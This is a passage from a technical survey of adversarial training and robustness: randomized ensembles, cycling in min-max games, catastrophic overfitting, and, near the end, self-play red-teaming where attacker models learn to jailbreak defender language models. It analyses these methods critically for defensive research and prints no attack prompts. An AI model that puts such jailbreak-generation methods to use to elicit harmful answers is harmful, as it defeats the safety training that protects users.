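For linear classifiers, if every member classifies an input correctly and some allowed perturbation fools at least one of them, ARC is guaranteed to find a perturbation that does so. It may not find the most damaging one. Finding the most damaging perturbation is NP-hard even for an equal mixture of linear classifiers, because, as Meunier and colleagues show, it amounts to finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a dataset.

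For neural networks, ARC linearly approximates each member around the current input, takes a limited step, and repeats. The guarantee does not cover this version. The table gives the resulting accuracies on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A grid search with adaptive PGD gave the first network a weight of about 0.9, so the ceiling column shows the result of the simpler arithmetic check with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

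| Network | Single network, PGD | BAT, adaptive PGD | Ceiling if the attacker targets only the first network | BAT, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 51.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 54.1% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 56.7% | 48.7% |

All five results under adaptive PGD exceed the ceiling, so they would be too high even if the second network were perfect. Dbouk and Shanbhag confirmed this for ResNet-20 by running ordinary PGD on the first network alone. When that network had a weight of 0.8 or more, this attack lowered accuracy more than adaptive PGD did.

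Every ensemble in the table does worse under ARC than the single network, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the single network was tested only against PGD. Against ARC, the single ResNet-20's accuracy is 42.4%, which puts the ensemble less than 2 points behind instead of 5. The gaps are similarly small on CIFAR-100 (18.4% for the single network and 17.5% for the ensemble) and on ImageNet (21.0% and 19.5%).

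The order reverses on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the single network keeps 49.0% and the ensemble 52.0%. The second SVHN network has zero accuracy under attack, so the stricter check limits the ensemble to $0.51\times0.1+0.49\times0.9$, or about 49%. ARC therefore missed some attacks here too, and the ensemble's higher score is not evidence that BAT works on SVHN.

Other methods that make networks differ from each other do even worse. DVERGE trains the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. Each of three DVERGE networks was about 87% accurate on attacks aimed at the others but failed completely on attacks aimed at itself. Choosing among the three at random gave 43.4% accuracy under adaptive PGD and 14.9% under ARC.

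Dbouk and Shanbhag report that, under ARC, the best weight for the first network in BAT is 1, which means not randomizing at all. Zhang and others also broke BAT independently in 2022. These results refute the claim that BAT makes networks more robust and discredit the attack used to support it. They don't contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, because it concerns exact best responses and a penalized attacker. They also don't affect the proofs that some mixtures have a lower adversarial risk than any of their members.

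### How much a weak member can contribute

The follow-up *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) works out what any randomized ensemble can achieve. With two members, the defender can always do best with either an equal mixture or a single network, as the matching penny gap implies.

Weights of 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.9 and 0.1, can therefore tie for best but can never be the unique optimum. If a grid search ranks either pair above all others, that is another sign of a faulty attack.

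For $M$ members with adversarial risks $\eta_1\le\dots\le\eta_M$, the risk of the ensemble satisfies

$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k}\;\le\;\eta(\alpha)\;\le\;\eta_M.$$

The lower bound describes the ideal case, where each perturbation fools only one of the $k$ best members. In BAT the second member has a risk of 1, so the bound is the smaller of $\eta_1$ and $1/2$. If the first member has an accuracy of 0.46 under attack, the ensemble cannot exceed 0.50, whatever the weights. Any improvement on 0.46 would require that, on more than 46% of all examples, the attacker could fool either network alone but not both with the same perturbation. The first network is vulnerable on only 54% of examples, so the two networks' weaknesses would have to be almost entirely separate.

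Dbouk and Shanbhag go further and argue that BAT has too few members to improve on its first network. If all the other members have a risk of 1, the ensemble needs at least $1/\eta_1$ members. This rules out a benefit for the ResNet-20 ensemble with $\ell_2$ attacks, where $\eta_1\approx0.39$ and the minimum is three members. But with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $\eta_1$ is above 0.5, so two members are enough in principle.

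The upper bound means that a randomized ensemble is never less robust than its worst member. An ensemble that averages its members' outputs can be. Suppose the points $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$ both have label $+1$, and two linear classifiers have scores $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. For $\varepsilon<0.7$, each classifier is robust on one of the points, but their average depends only on $x_1$ and misclassifies both.

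### Training every member against the whole ensemble

The theory suggests making every network robust and then reducing the overlap between their weaknesses. Meunier and colleagues had already trained every network against the whole mixture, and their mixtures showed a slight gain. Dbouk and Shanbhag do not include these mixtures in their main comparisons, so it is unclear whether that gain would hold under the ARC attack.

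Dbouk and Shanbhag's method, BARRE, adds networks one at a time. It trains the first with standard adversarial training. Each later network starts with the previous one's weights and trains on attacks against the current ensemble, including the new network. This keeps the new network from becoming defenseless like the second network in BAT. Every ten epochs (passes through the training data), BARRE recomputes the probabilities with a subgradient method, or by comparing a few candidates if there are at most three networks.

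The next table gives accuracies under ARC with $\varepsilon=8/255$. Every method runs one network per prediction, so predictions within each row take the same amount of compute. The independent ensembles contain ordinary adversarially trained networks that differ only in their random initialization. MRBoost trains ensembles that average their outputs, but here the ensemble picks one member at random. The ResNet-18 ensembles have four members and the others have five.

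| Network and dataset | Single | Independent | MRBoost | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-10 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 17.7% | 19.7% | 21.0% | 21.1% |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-100 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.2% | 26.7% | 25.7% | 26.9% |

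BARRE improves on the single network by about 3 to 5 points, but most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from randomizing over several networks, however they are trained. A randomized ensemble of independently trained networks gains about 3 to 4 points on that dataset, and BARRE adds another 0.3 to 1.6. ARC may also overestimate the accuracy of these ensembles, as it did on SVHN, so attacks it misses could account for part of the gain.

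BARRE gets its extra points by reducing the overlap between the perturbations that fool its networks, though this makes the later networks weaker individually. On CIFAR-10, five independent ResNet-20s average 42.1% accuracy under attack, and choosing among them at random adds 3.7 points. The BARRE networks average only 39.8%, but their ensemble scores 7.5 points higher than that.

The five BARRE networks still share many weaknesses. Given their individual risks, the lower bound would allow an accuracy of up to 87%, but the measured accuracy is 47%. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that perturbations tend to transfer from one network to another, which makes it hard to separate the networks' weaknesses.

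The main benefit of BARRE may be that it reduces the computation per prediction. With four ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, BARRE and an MRBoost ensemble that averages its members both have about 52% accuracy under attack, but BARRE needs a quarter of the computation. BARRE with MobileNetV1 has slightly higher accuracy under attack than a single ResNet-18 (49.9% versus 48.7%) and needs less than a third of the computation. However, the defender has to train and store several networks instead of one.

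## Why alternating best responses can cycle

Alternating best response is a form of adversarial training in which the attacker perturbs every training example in the worst way for the last model, and the defender then fits the best possible new model to the perturbed data. This procedure cycles in matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. It can also cycle when a pure equilibrium exists, as in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues.

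### A game with weak features

The defender chooses the weights $w$ of a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$, so its means in the two classes are mirror images. The features are independent given the label, but their distributions can otherwise have any shape. The attacker can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$ and tries to raise

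$$J(w,\delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w^\top(x+\delta(x,y))\big)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

which the defender tries to lower. The expectation is the average hinge loss, which is zero for an example classified correctly with a margin of at least 1. The other term penalizes large weights.

The worst perturbation shifts feature $i$ by $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. This shift is the same for every example in a class, so it moves the whole class toward the decision boundary. The loss is convex in the attacker's perturbation instead of concave, so the standard theorems on the existence of equilibria do not apply, and Balcan and colleagues had to prove existence separately.

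A feature counts as non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, so the attacker can make its two class means equal or reverse their order. This definition ignores the shapes of the two class distributions. A feature whose class means are $2.1\varepsilon$ apart counts as robust, although the attacker may be able to make its distributions nearly identical. A feature with equal class means counts as non-robust, even if its distributions differ so much in shape that no allowed perturbation could make them match.

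### One feature, step by step

In this example, a single feature has mean 0.01 in class $+1$ and little noise, with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\lambda=0.01$. All margins then stay far below 1, so the hinge loss is linear and the defender's best response to a perturbed mean $m$ is $w=m/\lambda=100m$. The table shows class $+1$, and class $-1$ is symmetric.

| Round | Attacker's shift | Perturbed mean | Refitted weight |
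|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.02 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −1 |
| 4 | +0.02 | 0.03 | 3 |

When the weight is positive, the attack moves the feature's mean below zero. The feature still predicts the label, but in reverse, so the defender flips the weight. The next attack then pushes the mean in the opposite direction, and the two sides keep alternating indefinitely.

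In equilibrium, the attacker shifts the mean by only $-0.01$, to zero. The feature then carries no information the defender can use, so the defender's best weight is 0. At that weight no shift affects the loss, so the attacker cannot gain by choosing a different shift. Pinot and colleagues would call this a pointless attack, but the equilibrium depends on it because the defender would start using the feature again if the attacker left the data alone.

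Ignoring the feature ($w=0$) is also the min-max solution. Its worst-case loss, including the penalty, is 1, compared with 1.035 at $w=-1$ and 1.075 at $w=3$.

### The theorems

In general, if a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next round is zero or negative, and vice versa. The defender never benefits from a weight whose sign disagrees with that of the perturbed mean, because setting that weight to zero reduces the penalty without raising the expected hinge loss.

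The weights can therefore converge only if those on non-robust features shrink to zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that this does not happen for one family of distributions. Each distribution has one robust feature, which equals the label with probability $p$, and many weak features with means below $\varepsilon/2$. If $p is not too high, and both $\lambda$ and the number of weak features are large enough, the weak features keep at least a fixed share of the squared weights in every round. The total weight also stays above a positive bound, so alternating best responses do not converge.

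A pure equilibrium still exists in every game of this kind. The attacker shifts each robust feature by the full $\varepsilon$ toward the boundary and each non-robust feature by just enough to make its mean zero. All equilibria have the same classifier, which gives every non-robust feature zero weight. This classifier, which Balcan and colleagues call robust, does not necessarily have a low adversarial risk. For example, if every feature is non-robust, all the weights are zero and the classifier cannot distinguish the classes.

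For a linear model, the defender can avoid the cycle by substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

This is an ordinary convex problem with a single solution, the equilibrium classifier. In the one-feature example, the loss rises on both sides of $w=0$, so nothing drives descent to cross to the other side and stay there.

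### Experiments

Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on synthetic data with 2,000 weak features, each with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. A robust feature matched the label 70% of the time, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.02. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Minimizing the worst-case loss directly gave 70% on both, the same accuracy as using the robust feature alone.

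The non-convergence theorem does not cover this experiment, because with $\lambda=0.01$ its condition would require $p$ to be negative. A direct calculation still predicts a cycle. A weight of 0.05 on each weak feature gives clean examples a margin of about 1 at a penalty of only 0.025, so the defender benefits from using these features. Under attack the margin becomes about $-1$, and the classifier fails on nearly every example. The next refit changes the weights to about $-0.05$, and the one after that to about 0.017.

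If the refits were exact, every second classifier would also get nearly all clean inputs wrong. The 100% clean accuracy suggests that the optimizer did not fully refit the model. Balcan and colleagues attribute the accuracy to the positive weights being larger in magnitude.

They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish 0s from 1s in MNIST with $\varepsilon=64/255$, taking five gradient steps in each round. After 10 rounds, accuracy under attack was about 20% for alternating training and 80% for direct minimization. The weights changed almost three times as much from one round to the next in alternating training as in direct minimization. At $\varepsilon=96/255$, accuracy under attack was 0% for alternating training and about 50% for direct minimization. At $\varepsilon=128/255$, it was 0% for both.

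### One gradient step per attack

The difference between the two methods on MNIST disappears if the defender takes only one gradient step per attack. In that case they are the same algorithm, because both compute the gradient at the input shifted by $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, although Balcan and colleagues call the similar results surprising. The methods differ only if the defender takes another step before updating the signs. A second step lowered the accuracy of alternating training by 10 points, and a third brought the loss to almost 20.

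This is the main limit on what the experiments imply about adversarial training in practice, which usually takes one gradient step per attack. In the one-feature example, a full refit is equivalent to a single gradient step with a learning rate of 100. With a smaller learning rate $\eta$, the weight eventually stays between $-0.01\eta$ and $0.03\eta$, so at $\eta=1$ the swing is a hundred times smaller than the cycle between $-1$ and 3. Taking five steps per attack makes the swing about five times wider.

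### Three ways to play the same game

Three procedures, all called min-max training, behave differently on the objective $xy$. The defender chooses $x \in [-1,1]$ to minimize $xy$, and the attacker chooses $y \in [-1,1]$ to maximize it. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$. In the table, each procedure starts from $x=0.5$ and $y=0$, and those that need a step size use $\eta=0.1$.

| Procedure | Update | Result |
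|---|---|---|
| Full refitting | $y=\mathrm{sign}(x)$, then $x=-\mathrm{sign}(y)$ | $x$ jumps between −1 and 1 |
| Simultaneous gradient steps | $x\leftarrow x-\eta y$ and $y\leftarrow y+\eta x$ | Distance from equilibrium grows to 0.82 in 100 steps |
| Descent on the worst-case loss $\lvert x\rvert$ | $x\leftarrow x-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$ | $x$ reaches 0 in 5 steps |

With simultaneous gradient steps, the players move at right angles to the line that joins them to the equilibrium. Squaring and adding the two updates gives

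$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

so each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but cannot reverse it. If the players take turns, so that the attacker responds to the updated $x$, they circle the equilibrium without spiraling outward, but they still do not converge.

Cycling also occurs with objectives that are not bilinear. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that cycles and recurrence occur in a large class of games that are neither convex for the minimizing player nor concave for the maximizing one.

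Adversarial training with PGD most closely resembles descent on the worst-case loss, because it computes a new attack from scratch for each batch. The spiral requires an attacker that keeps its state between updates, as a trained attack network does. With a fixed step size $\eta$, descent on $|x|$ usually leaves $x$ jumping back and forth within $\eta$ of zero. Reducing the step size over time removes this oscillation.

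### Fictitious play

Players can also avoid the cycle through fictitious play, which Brown proposed around 1950. Each player chooses the best response to the opponent's past actions, weighted by how often they occurred. Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' action frequencies converge to the set of equilibria in any finite zero-sum game.

The actions themselves need not settle down. Wang (2025) gives a rock-paper-scissors example in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. Both players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on in longer and longer runs. After 900 rounds the counts are 280, 300 and 320, close to the equal frequencies of the equilibrium, but the next 61 moves are all rock. If each player used its frequencies as a mixed strategy, the amounts each could gain by deviating alone would add up to 0.044, where a win is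 worth 1. This total falls like $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at this rate. Daskalakis and Pan refuted the strong form of the conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but their example relies on an adversary who breaks ties between equally good actions. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) defends a more precise version of the conjecture, and a fixed tie-breaking rule restores the rate in Daskalakis and Pan's game.

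Wang then found a game with 10 actions per player in which the possible gain falls only like $t^{-1/3}$, with no ties after the first round. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to a rate of $t^{-1/k}$ for every $k\ge2$, using $(k+1)^2-5$ actions. They checked the construction with the proof assistant Lean. For $k=8$, the game has 76 actions, and halving the possible gain eventually takes about 256 times as many rounds. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites a result of Harris that the continuous-time version of fictitious play converges much faster, at a rate of $1/T$ after time $T$.

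Responding to past play also works in the one-feature example. If the defender refits to all the attacks so far while the attacker still targets the latest model, the weight after $t$ rounds lies between $-1/t$ and $3/t$. The attacker keeps switching between full shifts of the mean up and down, but it shifts down about three times as often, so the average shift approaches the equilibrium value of $-0.01$.

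Averaging the original cycle afterwards does not have this effect. The weights $-1$ and 3 average to 1, not 0, and the shifts average to zero. The players have to respond to the averages during play.

### No-regret learning

Regret is the difference between what a player earned on average and what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponent. A no-regret algorithm makes regret vanish over time, whatever the opponent does. When both players use such algorithms in a finite zero-sum game, their average strategies approach equilibrium, because their combined gain from deviating from those averages equals the sum of their regrets.

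Follow the regularized leader, a common family of no-regret algorithms, chooses the mixed strategy that maximizes total payoff so far minus a penalty. The penalty keeps the player from jumping abruptly between actions. Abernethy and colleagues note that fictitious play is the version without a penalty. In discrete time, suitable penalties guarantee regret of order $1/\sqrt t$ in every finite game, so these algorithms avoid the very slow rates above.

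Regularization does not stop the cycling. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, study continuous-time versions of regularized learning algorithms in games with an equilibrium that uses every action, such as matching pennies. They prove that from almost any starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began infinitely often. Average regret still falls like $1/t$, so the time-averaged strategies approach equilibrium quickly even though the strategies themselves do not converge to it.

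Their proof combines two facts. The dynamics preserve volume in the space of payoff differences, so a cloud of starting points cannot shrink to a single point. A certain quantity also stays constant, which prevents the players from drifting off to infinity. In matching pennies with multiplicative weights, a standard member of the family, this means that

$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$$

never changes, where $p$ and $q$ are the players' probabilities of heads. The product is $1/16$ at equilibrium. Players who start at $p=0.8$ and $q=0.5$ keep it at $0.04$, so they circle the equilibrium forever.

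If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually stop using the actions that no equilibrium includes and can cycle among the rest. They settle on a single pair of strategies only when the game has a unique equilibrium and it is pure. The theorems of Mertikopoulos and colleagues cover finite games in continuous time, so they do not directly describe neural network training.

### Averaging strategies or weights

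For neural networks, the average strategy in these results is a classifier that picks randomly among the networks from different rounds. The guarantees do not apply to the single network produced by averaging those networks' weights.

A small example shows how different the two can be. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

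has two hidden units with input weights 1 and $-1$ and output weights 1 and $-1$, and it computes $f(x)=x$. Swapping the units reverses the order of the weights but leaves the function unchanged. Averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks sets them all to zero, so the resulting network outputs 0 for every input. A random choice between the two networks still gives $x$.

Weight averaging is safer for linear classifiers with a convex loss, because under any fixed attack the average model's loss is at most the average of the individual models' losses. But that average is low only with suitable training, as the mean weight of 1 in the one-feature cycle shows.

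### Damping the rotation

Other methods change the updates so that the current strategies converge, not just their averages. In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, compute the gradients there, and use them for the actual step from the original point. On $xy$, this multiplies the distance from equilibrium by

$$\sqrt{1-\eta^2+\eta^4},$$

which is below 1 when $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\eta=0.1$, the players in the earlier table move from a distance of 0.5 to about 0.30 in 100 steps, instead of moving out to 0.82. The price is a second gradient computation per step. Optimistic gradient methods avoid this cost by reusing the previous gradient to anticipate the next one. Negative momentum subtracts part of the last update, whereas ordinary momentum adds it.

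Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, use control theory to add feedback terms to both players' updates. They prove that with strong enough damping, the parameters' speed falls exponentially near a stationary point. The result doesn't bound the distance to the equilibrium, so the parameters could come to rest elsewhere.

The discrete algorithm also differs from the theory. With damping strength $\kappa$ and coupling strength $\beta$, the printed update multiplies the squared distance on $xy$ by

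$$(1+\eta\beta)^2+\eta^2(1-\kappa)^2.$$

The spiral therefore turns inward only if $\beta$ is negative, but Luo and colleagues list only positive values for their CIFAR-10 experiments. They tested the method on generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. On CIFAR-10, the method improved FID, an image-quality score for which lower is better, from 3.37 to 2.91. They did not test it on adversarially trained classifiers.

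## Training against a single or learned attacker

The attacker in the theory always finds the worst perturbation in the threat set. In practice, a classifier trains against one fixed method, a stock of attacks prepared in advance, or a second model that learns to attack. If $\mathcal B$ is the set of attack rules that such an attacker can produce, then

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal B}J(\theta,a)\;\le\;\max_a J(\theta,a)=\rho(\theta).$$

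Training therefore underestimates the worst-case loss, and even an exact equilibrium of the restricted game protects only against attacks in $\mathcal B$. One-step attacks such as FGSM also have the weakness that they follow the classifier's gradients, so the classifier influences which perturbations it is trained on.

### How a classifier can disarm a one-step attack

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM resisted FGSM but failed completely against PGD. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* how this can happen. For a flexible model, one-step training has at least two very different global minima. The classifier is robust at one of them, but at the other, which they call degenerate, the linear approximation behind FGSM fits the classifier's loss so poorly that the attack fails.

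A one-dimensional example shows a degenerate solution. Suppose an example's score after a perturbation $\delta\in[-1,1]$ is

$$m(\delta)=1-8\delta+9\delta^2,$$

and a positive score is correct. The slope at 0 is $-8$, so FGSM expects a score of $-7$ at $\delta=1$ and jumps there. The actual score is 2, which is better than the score of 1 without any attack. Yet at $\delta=0.5$ the score is $-0.75$, and PGD with steps of 0.25 gets there in two steps. Training on the FGSM example never checks that point.

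Tramèr and colleagues found that one-step attacks on adversarially trained networks produced examples that even undefended networks classified easily. The networks had weakened the attack itself rather than only learning to resist its examples.

A random starting point makes this harder. In the example, a uniformly random start followed by a step of length 1 lands on a misclassified point about 29% of the time, so the dip now worsens the defender's score. According to *SORA* (2026), Wong and others showed in 2020 that random starts can prevent the collapse of FGSM training.

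As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which adds examples made by attacking other, pretrained networks. These attacks do not depend on the gradients of the network being trained, so it cannot weaken them. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) explains that the method relies on perturbations transferring from one network to another. But a pool of pretrained networks is still a fixed attacker, so the classifier may fail against a new attacker. The alternative is to train with a multi-step attack, which takes more computation.

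### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training often works well for many epochs and then fails abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and $\varepsilon=8/255$. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network stayed robust to FGSM. The collapse occurred between epochs 19 and 21 for all three random seeds.

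Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches. The table compares the last healthy checkpoint with the next one.

| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 0 means the training attack no longer points in a damaging direction. A weak iterative attack also failed to reveal the problem, since accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86%. There was some warning in the cosine, which fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

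Researchers disagree about the cause. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points to abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss falls under an attack meant to raise it, as in the one-dimensional example. A few of them appear before the collapse, and penalizing them prevents it in experiments. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) instead penalize misalignment between gradients at nearby points. In the example, the slope changes from $-8$ at $\delta=0$ to $+10$ at $\delta=1$, so their penalty would discourage this curve. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, where a network learns to react to a trigger in the input.

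Pan concludes that the collapse occurs because the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. Pan measured loss and accuracy along a straight line from an exponential moving average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the weights themselves, to the current weights. Along lines that ended at weights from after the collapse, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value.

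This shows that the training loss gives little warning of the collapse, but not that the drift is random. The path starts at the average, so it does not directly compare the training loss just before and just after the collapse, and gradient steps could still have favored the change. Pan also assumes that the drift has no persistent direction. Pan acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, but most of the measurements come from such runs.

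The average kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse, partly because it changes slowly. Each batch moves it only 0.05% of the way toward the current weights, so after 100 batches about 95% of it still comes from earlier weights. Pan argues that random drift grows in the weights and shrinks in their average. However, the average over a whole random walk also grows, with about a third of the walk's variance. Stronger evidence comes from 11 CIFAR-10 runs where the weights collapsed. The average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of them and never collapsed in the other seven.

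Pan's fix resets the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on validation images drops too far below its best value. The underlying method still trains with a one-step attack, and it penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Half of its CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did. Accuracy with resets was 50.5% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Resets did not fix plain FGSM training. The fix also requires a multi-step attack, because it runs PGD on the validation images once per epoch.

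### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is a slower failure that occurs even in training with multi-step attacks. As training continues, accuracy under attack on new examples declines. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang and others, 2023) attributes this to the defender becoming too strong for the attacker. If so, strengthening the attacker or restricting the defender should slow the decline.

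*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead attributes the decline in robustness to the network forgetting features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Its measurements also show that these features almost disappear after catastrophic overfitting. The two accounts are compatible, since an imbalance could cause the forgetting. But the forgetting could also result from the lost robustness, so it does not by itself show what started the decline.

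### Networks that learn to attack

A trained attack network maps each input to a perturbation in a single pass, so it can take less compute than running PGD from scratch. But it may be unable to represent the best attack. Suppose a classifier predicts $+1$ only between $-0.5$ and $10.5$, the inputs 0 and 10 both have label $+1$, and $\varepsilon=1$. Moving 0 left by 1 and 10 right by 1 fools the classifier on both, so the adversarial risk is 100%. An attack network that can only shift every input by the same amount fools it on at most one of them, so the measured error is at most 50%.

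Training the attack network can also fail to find the best attack it can represent. Unlike PGD, an attack network can be part of the cycles described in the previous section.

*UniGame* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains such an attacker inside a model that both answers questions about images and generates them. The attacker, a three-layer network, perturbs the model's internal representation of an image, and the model turns the result into a new image. A filter discards images that no longer match their description. The part of the model that answers questions then trains on clean images and a store of the hardest generated ones.

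Su and colleagues claim that gradient descent-ascent with small enough steps approaches a stationary point. They assume a smooth loss, closed and bounded convex parameter sets, and an objective that is locally concave in the attacker's parameters. These assumptions are not enough, because the objective $xy$ from the previous section satisfies them, yet simultaneous gradient steps on it spiral outward.

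Su and colleagues describe the analysis as idealized, and it differs from their system in two other ways. An attack network with several layers generally does not give a concave objective, and the two players do not optimize a common loss because the defender learns from stored examples from earlier versions of the attacker.

In experiments by Su and colleagues, long attacker phases caused oscillations while the defender caught up. They describe the alternation as a stable tug-of-war, which they controlled with short turns and a learning rate 250 times higher for the attacker than for the defender. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.6% on NaturalBench, which contains difficult questions about natural images, and from 34.2% to 40.4% on AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to mislead models. Neither benchmark tests the trained model against its worst-case perturbation, so the gains do not show a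 lower adversarial risk.

### Equilibrium claims for language models

For a language model, the attacker writes a prompt and the defender writes a response. A successful attack, or jailbreak, gets the defender to give a harmful answer it was trained to avoid. There is no $\varepsilon$, so the threat set is usually every prompt that preserves the intent of some original request.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The paper considers a zero-sum game where the defender earns $-1$ for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one, and proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt. If some prompt produced an unsafe response, the attacker could always send it, and the defender would earn $-1$.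 The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which contradicts equilibrium.

The proof is correct for that game, but Liu and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee convergence to an equilibrium. The proof also assumes the defender can choose any response to any prompt, but a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts. In Self-RedTeam the attacker shares those weights too, so neither player can deviate alone.

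The actual training also rewards both players for following a format and penalizes the defender for refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues interpret these extra terms as constraints on the players and say that the theorem still applies unchanged. But the constraint against refusing harmless requests rules out the defender that refuses everything, so the proof needs the substantial assumption that another defender satisfies the constraints and is safe on every prompt.

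*MAGIC* (2026) uses a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. When the game is not zero-sum, an ordinary Nash equilibrium could leave the defender unsafe on prompts that the attacker has no reason to send.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trains separate attacker and defender networks in a non-zero-sum game called AdvGame. In a zero-sum version, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

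Both players also pay a penalty for moving away from their starting models. For a defender that knows the original request $s$ and whether it is harmful, the best response to a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(s,x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $R$ is the reward for response $y$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If a safe response earns 1, an unsafe one earns 0, and the starting model is equally likely to give either, then with $\beta=0.1$ the unsafe response keeps a probability of about 0.005%. The theoretical endpoint is therefore very safe in this case but not perfectly safe.

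Paulus and colleagues argue that the game has a unique equilibrium because the defender's best response does not depend on the attacker's strategy. Their argument treats the response to each prompt as a separate choice, although they trained networks with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It also assumes the defender has information beyond the prompt, but they acknowledge that the real defender sees only the prompt. If an ambiguous prompt comes from a harmful request 80% of the time, deflecting it may be best, but complying may be best if the attacker lowers this share to 20%. The defender's best response then depends on the attacker's strategy, so the argument does not establish a unique equilibrium for the game they used in training.

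Other work makes stronger claims. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) introduces DuoGuard, which trains a generator of synthetic examples together with a classifier that flags unsafe text. For a theoretical setting only, the paper proves that training converges linearly to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. The trained classifier, with half a billion parameters, outperformed larger ones by about 10% on average, but this does not show that training reached the equilibrium. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) earlier claimed convergence for two language models, with constraints to keep the attacks diverse.

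### Cycling and loss of diversity

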